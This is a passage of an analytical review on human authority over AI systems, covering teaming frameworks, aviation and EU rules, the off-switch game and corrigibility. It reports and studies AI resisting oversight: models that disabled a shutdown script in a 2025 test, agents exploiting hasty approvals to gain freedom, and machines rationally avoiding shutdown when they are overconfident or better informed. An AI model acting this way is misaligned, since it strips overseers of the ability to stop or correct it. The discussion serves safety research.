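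None of the studies in the review tested who overrules whom, or whether the human overrules the AI in time. The review also presents design principles for airliners with a single pilot, an intelligent cockpit and a ground station, but reports no trial of the complete design. The pilot is supposed to have final control. If the ground station could take over when the pilot fell ill, the designers would have to decide which human was the leader.

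Gao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has properly explored the best way to transfer control between people and AI, and that researchers lack the long-term data to tell whether people lose their skills. The 2025 paper likewise called human leadership underexplored and said the field lacked theoretical models that experiments could test. The framework therefore remains a proposal for keeping people in charge. The evidence so far supports one part of it, the information on the driver's screen.

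### Handlers and working dogs

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), Nathan Wood, who writes on the ethics of military AI at Hamburg University of Technology, proposes a different model of leadership, in which people who work with autonomous and opaque AI systems in war or medicine see themselves as handlers instead of users. His main example is the combat dog, which handlers can train to be highly reliable but which may still act against their wishes.

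He prefers this comparison to two that other writers have used. Comparing military AI to child soldiers overstates its unpredictability and raises moral problems of its own. Comparing a human-AI team to a centaur suggests a single body with one will, which hides the possibility that the machine will do something its human partner never intended.

Wood argues that a handler's control depends more on familiarity with the dog than on explanations. Nobody can look inside a dog's mind, but a good handler senses when the dog is about to misbehave, which requires knowing how it was trained. Two Labradors may both fetch on command, but one trained for hunting will bolt over any obstacle, while one trained to assist a blind person will first make sure that the person is safe.

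Wood therefore wants handlers to be present while developers train an AI system, so that they see its mistakes and can try to trick or break it. In the field, an officer may order an attack, but the handler must judge whether using the system would be lawful and halt the strike if it would not. Afterwards, the handler helps technicians find out what went wrong and has a say in any retraining. Because the handler decides when to "take off the leash", the handler is responsible for what the system does.

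Wood sets out several limits to the comparison. A frightened dog makes a mistake in one place, whereas an error in networked software can appear on many machines at once. People can also become too attached to machines. He cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot, which defeats the purpose of sending a robot. Wood suggests that handlers could bond with an AI program that moves between machines, so they remain willing to sacrifice the machine.

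He also wants handlers to view the AI system as a teammate, even though he doesn't think it is an agent, because he thinks this will make them more cautious. Someone who thinks of the system as a hammer will expect it to do only what she makes it do. This is a fair point about unpredictable software, but viewing the system as a teammate could also make handlers less careful. In an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, managers whose organisation charts included AI agents caught fewer errors when the AI was presented as an "employee". Wood compares the system to a dog, which suggests less competence than an employee, so his version may be safer. He acknowledges that thinking of AI as a familiar animal might reduce scrutiny and leaves this to future research.

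Familiarity is also less dependable than Wood suggests. The students who inspected circuit boards with Panda watched it get everything right for most of the session, then missed more of its mistakes than people working alone. Wood's handlers would have seen their system fail during training, which might keep them alert. But a supplier can replace the model behind the accounting firm's agent overnight, and what the programmer has learnt about it over six months may no longer apply. Wood concedes in a footnote that even dog owners who know their pets well are not always good at predicting their behaviour.

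### What the employer has to provide

A handler who may refuse to use a system needs an employer who accepts the refusal. Thomas Herrmann, who studies work and technology at the University of Bochum, addresses the employer's role in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026). He draws on two case studies of predictive maintenance, which uses sensor data to forecast when machines will need repair.

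The first case was the chassis division of a German car manufacturer, with about 1,500 staff. Its system issued so many false warnings that operators, who had to inspect the plant each time, began saving up the warnings and deciding which were urgent. The second was a pump manufacturer, where technicians and data analysts worked out together why the AI had flagged a reading. They considered turning what they learnt into rules that people could read.

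Herrmann argues that people can overrule an AI system only if their organisation makes it possible. Managers have to allow time for checking a result and considering the explanation. Employees need to know that colleagues and supervisors will appreciate it when they challenge the system. If an operator overrides an alarm, the service team must be able to understand why.

He then imagines the maintenance system as a teammate. It would join the meeting about a warning, justify the warning, propose a repair and discuss the alternatives. The staff would regularly review its performance and negotiate which tasks to give it, perhaps including the choice of repair date and crew. This would save managers some work but increase the risk of losing control, so Herrmann leaves the final decision to humans. Neither company had such a teammate. Herrmann took the role from other research and applied it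 to the cases, so the cases can't show how such a meeting would go.

The car manufacturer's case shows that putting "humans" in charge leaves open which humans. Managers considered letting only a few "key users" adjust the system, because they feared that other employees would change its thresholds to reduce their own maintenance work. Plant operators objected that key users would be too far from the machines to judge. Both arrangements have a human leader, but they give control to people with different knowledge and interests.

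### From naming a leader to giving her control

All three proposals put people above the AI system, but they differ in whom they hold responsible and how they would help that person.

| Proposal | Who leads | Who answers for mistakes | What helps the leader use her authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Gao and their colleagues | The person working with the AI, such as the driver | The human operator, despite the talk of "shared responsibilities" | An interface that shows what the AI perceives and expects |
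| Wood | The handler, under an officer's orders | The handler | Experience of the system in training, use and repair |
| Herrmann | Employees, within rules that managers set | The people who make the final decision | Time, training and colleagues who support a challenge |

Naming someone leader gives them only formal authority. If the accounting firm named the programmer team leader, she would still have twenty fixes to read by ten o'clock. The proposed measures address different parts of the NATO group's conditions for control. Xu and Gao's interface would help her understand the situation, Wood's training would help her predict the agent, and only Herrmann's practices deal directly with her time and her freedom to say no. The firm could adopt all of these measures together.

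Wood assigns responsibility most clearly, which also makes his proposal the easiest to misuse. His handler has helped to train the system and can refuse to deploy it, but the programmer works with a finished product and may know very little about how the supplier trained it. If the firm called her the agent's handler without giving her a handler's powers, she would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she had little control over.

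### When the driver and the car disagree

People can share control of a task with a machine and still have "ultimate authority". In cooperative control, as Gao and colleagues define it, each does a separate part of the job, as when the car manages the speed and the driver steers. In shared control, both work on the same action at once, as when the car applies force to the steering wheel while the driver is turning it. The driver can have the final say in either arrangement, provided that she can overpower the car.

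*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compared shared steering with having the driver and the car take turns. Participants reported feeling more in control with shared steering, where they could act on the wheel throughout. But when the wheel pushed against what they intended to do, some felt that the car was taking control away from them. These reports of perceived control suggest that drivers are comfortable sharing the steering until the car's steering conflicts with their intentions.

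Gao and colleagues describe four ways for control to change hands, depending on who starts the change and who ends up with control.

| | The human gains control | The AI gains control |
|---|---|---|
| The human starts it | Human override | Handover |
| The AI starts it | Takeover | AI override |

A takeover is a weaker guarantee of the human's final authority than it is said to be, because it begins when the machine can't handle the situation. When the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disconnected, the pilots had full control of the aircraft but were badly placed to use it.

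AI override conflicts with human authority most directly. Gao and colleagues expect it to happen only rarely, when the human is performing very badly. For example, a car might stop a driver from changing lanes when she hasn't seen the motorcyclist beside her. This takes away her control for a second and may save a life. Most people would probably want a car to do this, just as they want an aircraft to block reverse thrust in mid-air.

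Designers can reconcile such a car with human authority by letting people decide beforehand when it may resist its driver. But "ultimate human authority" then lies with the people who wrote the rule, not with the driver when she turns the wheel. A manufacturer that advertises her as the final controller should disclose that the car may resist her.

### Copying human thought

Shneiderman warned that designers who think of AI as a teammate will copy people. Xu and Gao come close to inviting this when they write that the AI side of their framework "mimics" the human side and encourage researchers to imitate mature human teamwork.

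Some of this copying is harmless, because sensing, reasoning and forecasting are general enough terms to describe a weather service too. A car can do all three with radar, which works in fog that a driver can't see through. Using the same three levels for the car and the driver also gives designers a practical way to decide what to show on the driver's screen.

Using the same labels for the human and the machine can hide differences in how they work. If the car's screen highlights a ball in the road, the driver may assume that the car has also predicted that a child will follow, when it may only have recognised the ball. Hollnagel and Woods's own approach offers some protection against this because it concentrates on what the joint system does. An engineer who follows it would test whether the driver and car together slow down when a ball appears, whatever the diagram shows inside each of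 them.

By 2025, Gao and colleagues had become more cautious and wrote that imitating human teams should not be the goal. Yet in the same paper they rank AI agents on a scale whose highest level adds a personality, with emotion and character. A car can warn its driver about a ball without having either. The framework doesn't require designers to imitate people, but it gives them few reasons to avoid it.

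### Would a supertool be any different?

Calling Xu and Gao's co-driver a supertool would not by itself change how it brakes. Xu and Gao also agree with Shneiderman that humans should be in charge. In their 2026 review, Gao and colleagues present Shneiderman's two axes beside Xu's model and say that both give humans the final say.

The name could still affect what an organisation does. In Herrmann's account, a company that treats its maintenance system as a "powerful tool" trains the operator and leaves him to draw his own conclusions. It schedules no meetings to discuss doubtful warnings and no extra time for explanations. This is cheap and respects his independence, but it may leave him overwhelmed by a system too complex for one person to assess. A company could provide such meetings and extra time for a tool, though it may be less likely to think of them.

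The Zhejiang team's 2026 review suggests that AI systems could build their own model of how far to trust a person, based on the person's condition, behaviour and performance. A system that did this would be hard to describe as a tool. A car might use such a model to judge whether a drowsy driver is fit to take the wheel. The accounting firm's agent might refuse an approval that the programmer gave four seconds after opening a 400-line fix. She and the customers might later be glad it did. But the agent would be assessing its own leader, and the firm would have to decide whether she could overrule the assessment.

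## How authority can be built into a human-AI team

Suppose a passenger on an airliner appears to have a heart attack an hour before landing. The AI copilot can work out in seconds which airports are within reach, but someone still has to propose an airport, choose it and turn the aircraft, and someone has to be able to cancel the turn. Designers can give each of these powers to the captain or the copilot, and calling the captain the leader doesn't specify which ones the captain has.

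### NASA's diversion planner

NASA researchers tried one way of dividing these powers while studying whether a single pilot, with help from the ground, could fly an airliner that now needs two. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, describes six experiments from this work. As the researchers automated more of the ground station, participants began to distrust it because they couldn't tell why it recommended one airport over another. One participant wasn't always sure whether the software prioritized weather, distance or time, and so tended to rely on their own judgement.

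The researchers responded by making the software more like a teammate. They took three tenets from crew resource management, the methods airline crews use to work together. Transparency means the pilot can understand what the software is doing and why. Two-way communication means the pilot and the software can exchange information and settle goals in a language both can use. Operator-directed execution means the pilot decides which tasks to hand to the software and is responsible for the final decision.

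The captain starts by calling a "play", a plan agreed in advance that divides tasks between her and the software. The software then ranks airports, using preset weights for factors such as arrival time and available services. Suppose its first choice is 20 minutes away but has no hospital nearby, while another airport is 35 minutes away and close to a cardiac unit. The captain moves a slider to give services more weight, and the second airport goes to the top of the list. The software proposes an airport, but the captain makes the choice and changes the route. If she does nothing, the aircraft flies on to its original destination.

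Six people tested the tools on the ground, each monitoring about 30 aircraft, and their workload was lower with the tools than without. Twelve airline pilots tested the cockpit version and preferred having the tools, but their ratings of situation awareness, workload and trust were no different with them. The paper's abstract nevertheless mentions reduced workload. Most of the published results are ratings and comments, so they don't show whether a captain would notice if the planner recommended the wrong airport.

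In *Human Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)*, Shively (2021) later added shared situation awareness and meaningful human control to NASA's list of principles. Without these, a captain could have a transparent planner and the final say but no time to use either.

### Who can do each step and who can help

NASA's tenets describe a good working relationship, but an engineer also needs to know which parts of the job require that relationship. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a method for finding out. Its definition of interdependence covers more than needing another's help. Some dependencies are "hard", because one party can't do the job without the other, while others are "soft", such as a colleague's remark that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft dependencies.

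In Johnson and colleagues' method, the designer breaks a job into steps and assesses how well one party can do each step and what the other could contribute. The designer then swaps the roles and assesses each step again. The table below applies the method to the diversion, using words in place of the original colours. The ratings are assumed for the example.

| Step | If the copilot does it | What the captain can add | If the captain does it | What the copilot can add |
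|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find out how ill the passenger is | Can do part of it | Essential: what the cabin crew report | Can do it | Nothing |
| Find airports within reach | Usually reliable | Reliability: she checks the latest weather | Usually reliable | Reliability: it checks every airport |
| Choose an airport | Can do part of it | Essential: how to weigh the passenger's needs against a riskier landing | Can do it | Speed: it compares arrival times |
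| Change the route | Can do it | Nothing | Can do it | Speed: it fills in the new route |

The designer then works out what each party must be able to see, predict and direct. When the captain checks the airports, for example, the copilot must show how old its weather report is (observability). She needs to know that it will never start a turn before she confirms the route (predictability), and she must be able to exclude an airport (directability). Johnson and colleagues advise against maximising any of the three, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

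They developed the method partly through a 2013 robotics contest with 26 teams from eight countries, which their own institute's team won. The win is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much was due to the method and how much to the engineers. The table also leaves out timing. *A Network-Based Framework for Modeling and Analyzing Human–Robot Coordination Strategies* (2025) says the few frameworks for early design are qualitative or static, and proposes simulating how the work unfolds. In a diversion, a simulation could show that the cabin crew call the captain just as the copilot needs her to check the weather.

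A bigger gap, for keeping people in charge, is that the ratings cover only ability. In the last row the copilot can change the route alone, but the table doesn't show whether it is allowed to. A designer who wants the captain to have authority has to add two columns, one for who decides at each step and one for who can stop it.

### Levels of autonomy for agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides something close to those columns. It defines five levels by the user's role and treats autonomy as a choice developers make separately from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The table applies the levels to the diversion.

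| Level and user's role | Who proposes | Who decides | Who acts | How the captain can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The captain, with suggestions from the copilot | The captain | The captain, or the copilot when she asks | She withholds the instruction |
| 2. Collaborator | Either | The captain, who can edit any plan | Both, on separate tasks | She takes over any task |
| 3. Consultant | The copilot | The copilot, after asking what she prefers | The copilot | She pauses it or requests a change, but may be unable to take over |
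| 4. Approver | The copilot | The copilot, except where it needs her approval | The copilot | She refuses approval |
| 5. Observer | The copilot | The copilot | The copilot | She uses an emergency off-switch |

The captain's authority changes most between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 copilot may do most of the flying, but the captain can take back any task. At level 3, she may have to ask the copilot to change course and wait for it to comply. The NASA planner falls between levels 1 and 2.

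The accounting firm's programmer is a level 4 user. Feng and colleagues worry that users at this level will approve things without thinking, and that an agent with its own goals could exploit this to gain more freedom. At level 5, the off-switch is a poor safeguard for an aircraft, because using it mid-turn would give the captain an aircraft she hadn't been flying. Feng and colleagues still think level 5 might be justified where users make the results worse, or where the agent can't affect anything outside a closed environment.

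One proposal is for an independent body to test agents and certify the highest level of autonomy at which each may operate. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and a person then gives it more and more help until it succeeds often enough. The amount of help it needed determines its level. This partly undoes the separation between autonomy and ability, because an agent that never asks before acting but does the tasks badly would need a lot of help and so receive a low level. A certificate meant to assure people that an agent will consult them might therefore reflect only the agent's poor performance.

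*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has adopted the five levels to decide how strictly an organisation should govern an agent. But "collaborator" and "human control" don't have settled meanings. Feng's "collaborator" is a user who can take over at any moment, while a different scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses "AI as a collaborator" to mean an equal partner. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compared two online communities devoted to AI agents. The idea of human control mainly concerned limits on what an agent may do in one community, and whether people should trust what agents write in the other. A buyer who sees either term in a contract should ask who can stop which actions.

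### Cooperation and collaboration in European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) draws similar distinctions in the guidance it published in March 2024, the second issue of its concept paper on AI. A Level 1 system helps a person who makes and carries out every decision. A Level 2 system can choose and carry out actions itself, but the person oversees everything, can override it at any time and remains accountable. A Level 3 system has full authority, with a person monitoring it from a distance (3A) or nobody monitoring it (3B).

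EASA splits Level 2 into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). In cooperation, the system helps the person reach their own goal and follows a fixed division of tasks. The captain might choose the airport and have the copilot fly the descent while she talks to the doctor on board. In collaboration, the two share a goal and a picture of the situation, and can divide the work differently as things change. If fog closes the chosen airport, the copilot might suggest managing the speed and looking for another airport while the captain deals with air traffic control. EASA notes that such a system has a "situation representation" rather than real situation awareness.

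Even in collaboration, the full set of tasks that the system may ever perform is fixed in advance, and the captain and the system can renegotiate only how they divide those tasks during the flight. They also cannot hold the same task at once, which rules out anything like shared steering in a car. In EASA's example, the system manages the speed of a descent while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. She keeps the right to override the throttles, but if she does, she has to understand what the system was doing with them and why. EASA also said it would at first refuse machine learning in the parts of a system that need the highest levels of safety assurance.

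This guidance is not law, and it is changing. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI that assists people or works with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March, that the agency had not published its responses as of September, and that a second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3, and took comments until 12 August.

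*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the new issue, reports that the term "human-AI teaming" there refers only to collaboration. The post also describes two ways to oversee a Level 3 system. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, separate software does the monitoring instead of a person. Delegated oversight might well catch errors that a tired person would miss, but no person would have the power to stop anything during the flight, so human authority would be limited to what people decided beforehand.

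The systems developers are showing now are more modest. One of ten finalists in a competition EASA ran in September was a cockpit aid that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainties. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, insists that the pilot still makes the decisions. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) warned that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic when things go wrong.

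### The human oversight article of the EU AI Act

Outside aviation, the main European rule is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024. It requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

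The two articles address much of what the NATO group thought control requires, including the risk that someone who believes everything on the screen won't use a stop button. They don't specify how much time a person must have to check the system's output. A company could give a recruiter training, authority and a stop button, but require them to check 400 applications in a morning, and still argue that it had complied. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as "effective" oversight.

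The obligations, which were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, have also been delayed. In June the EU Council gave final approval to a package of changes, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives the package's proposed dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover. THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) discusses a separate set of new rules that began to apply on 2 December 2026.

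An aircraft's copilot would not fall directly under Article 14. The Act leaves aviation to its own regulator, EASA, which wrote its proposed rules in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The accounting firm's agent is probably not high-risk, since it only repairs billing software. But if it began to monitor and evaluate how carefully the programmer approved fixes, it might come under the Act's rules on AI that assesses employees.

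### Why a capable machine would let a person stop it

All these arrangements work only if the machine does what its designers intended when the captain says no. An agent that pursues a goal single-mindedly has a reason to prevent her from stopping it, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks designers should therefore make the machine uncertain about what the goal is.

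*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) described what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a machine both try to maximise the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*_H, *a*_M; *θ*), which depends on the situation *s*, their actions *a*_H and *a*_M, and the human's values *θ*. The human knows *θ*, but the machine starts with only a range of possibilities. In the diversion, *θ* might include how much extra landing risk the captain would accept to get the passenger to hospital 15 minutes sooner. With NASA's planner, she sets such values using the sliders. A machine in an assistance game would also learn them from her actions. If she rejected the nearest airport because of a crosswind, it would infer that she cares more about landing risk than it had assumed.

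The same researchers applied this idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). The machine can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it.

Suppose the copilot is considering a diversion that is worth +10 if the captain would want it and −10 if she wouldn't, and *p* is the chance that she would. Acting at once is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10, on average. Stopping is worth 0. If it waits, the captain allows good diversions and blocks bad ones, except that she makes the wrong choice in a fraction *e* of cases. Waiting is then worth

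10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10*p* − 10*e*.

| Chance the diversion is good | Act | Stop | Wait for a captain who is never wrong | Wait for a captain who is wrong 10% of the time | Waiting beats acting if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 0.05 |

Waiting is better than acting when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, the chance that the copilot would be wrong if it acted alone. So the copilot leaves the decision to the captain only if she makes fewer mistakes than it does. The override calculation for the programmer gives the same condition when she is equally likely to misjudge a good fix and a bad one.

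If the captain never makes mistakes, the copilot never loses by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in general for a rational human. The result is attractive because the machine leaves its off-switch alone for the sake of the goal it shares with the human. But real captains make mistakes, so whether the copilot should wait depends on how reliable the captain is and how confident the copilot is in its own choice. If the copilot is 60% confident, it should wait even for a captain who is wrong a third of the time. If it is 95% confident, it should overrule a captain who is right in 94 cases out of 100. At that confidence, if the delay makes the outcome half a point worse for the passenger, even a perfect captain is no longer worth waiting for.

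The machine's reason to defer therefore shrinks as it becomes more confident, at a rate that depends on the stakes. If a bad diversion lost 100 points instead of 10, a copilot that was 95 per cent sure would gain 4.5 points on average by acting and 9.5 − 14.5*e* by waiting, where *e* is the captain's error rate. It should therefore wait if *e* is below about 0.34. Uncertainty gives a machine a much stronger reason to accept a veto over potentially disastrous actions than over routine ones.

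### Confidence that turns out to be wrong

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one version of this worry "the problem of fully updated deference". Once a machine has learnt all it can about what people want, it learns nothing new from their attempts to stop it, so it has no further reason to allow them. Defenders of assistance games can reply that a machine that had really learnt what people want would resist only mistaken attempts to stop it. Russell also argues that machines should never become completely certain about human preferences, partly because those preferences change.

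The reply works only if the machine's confidence is justified. An overconfident machine has no incentive in the game to wait, even though that is when the human most needs to be able to stop it. Suppose the copilot estimates a 95 per cent chance that a diversion is right, when the real chance is 60 per cent. It acts at once and gains 2 points on average, but would have gained 5 by waiting for a captain who is wrong a tenth of the time.

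Carey made a similar objection formally in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). A machine can lose the incentive to obey a shutdown command if programmers make a mistake in the set of goals it considers possible. Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as one small, checked component working, rather than on the whole model of human values being right. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that a robot can serve an imperfect person better by inferring what she wants than by following every order literally, but this advantage can disappear if the robot has misunderstood what she cares about. Milli and colleagues suggest that robots should sometimes depart from orders but err on the side of obedience.

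The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption and find that a machine may then do best by avoiding shutdown, even when it shares the goal of a perfectly rational human. If the copilot can see ice on the runway ahead and the captain can't, her veto is less informed than its plan. The copilot can address this by telling her about the ice, as NASA's tenets require. But Garber and colleagues also found cases in which allowing limited communication made the machine defer less. For instance, if she can send it one short message, it may learn enough to go ahead without her. More communication never made the joint result worse in their model, so a change that improves teamwork can also reduce human authority.

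### What developers tell their models

Companies write down how today's leading models should treat the people they work for and train the models to behave that way, rather than relying on assistance games alone. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published such documents, which handle authority differently.

Anthropic released a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. It describes Claude's role as an "AI collaborator" but concedes that the term isn't ideal, because "collaborator" can imply more shared ownership of the work than Claude usually has. Critics of the word "teammate" have raised a similar objection, but Anthropic kept "collaborator".

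Anthropic asks Claude to place a very high priority on not undermining people's legitimate ability to oversee and correct AI, generally above its broader ethical judgement. Claude may still argue with an order or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but it may not lie to the people overseeing it, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist being shut down or retrained. Anthropic reasons that training is imperfect and nobody can yet verify a model's values well enough to rely on them, so people need to be able to correct a model that turns out to have bad values.

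Anthropic does not want this priority to depend on Claude's doubts about its own judgement. In the off-switch game, a copilot with this priority would wait whether its confidence was 0.95 or 0.6. If the captain is wrong a tenth of the time, waiting at 0.95 scores half a point less than acting when that confidence is justified, and three points more when the true chance is only 0.6. Always waiting is then the better policy if more than one in seven of the copilot's confident judgements are mistaken in this way. Neither the captain nor the copilot can easily find out that proportion, which is a good reason not to let the copilot decide case by case. The policy gives worse results if Claude's judgement is good, and Anthropic acknowledges that its compromise between obedience and independent judgement carries some of the risks of both.

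OpenAI's *Model Spec* relies more on rank. The September 2025 version has a "chain of command" with OpenAI's own rules at the top, followed by instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's instructions, and finally default guidelines that any of them can change. Web pages and files that the model reads have no authority of their own, so the model shouldn't obey an instruction in a document to ignore its user. OpenAI also tells the model not to pursue goals of its own, such as avoiding shutdown. For longer jobs, the model should agree with the user on what it may do and spend, and on when it must stop unless someone renews its permission.

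A ranking of this kind keeps people in charge, but they may not be the people doing the work. If the accounting firm bought an agent built on such a model, the vendor's instructions would outrank the programmer's. If an aircraft manufacturer built an AI copilot this way, the manufacturer would be the developer and the captain would be a user. But aviation law gives the captain final authority over the flight, so the manufacturer would have to write her authority into its instructions, including what happens when she wants to exceed its limits.

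Published rules also don't guarantee behaviour. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several leading models sometimes disabled the shutdown script to complete the work, even when told not to interfere. Newer models have replaced these, and the test was artificial, but this is the kind of failure Carey had in mind when recommending a small component that works whatever the rest of the system has learnt. The accounting firm can build one without understanding the model, by withholding the credentials for releasing code from the agent so that only the programmer can release a fix.
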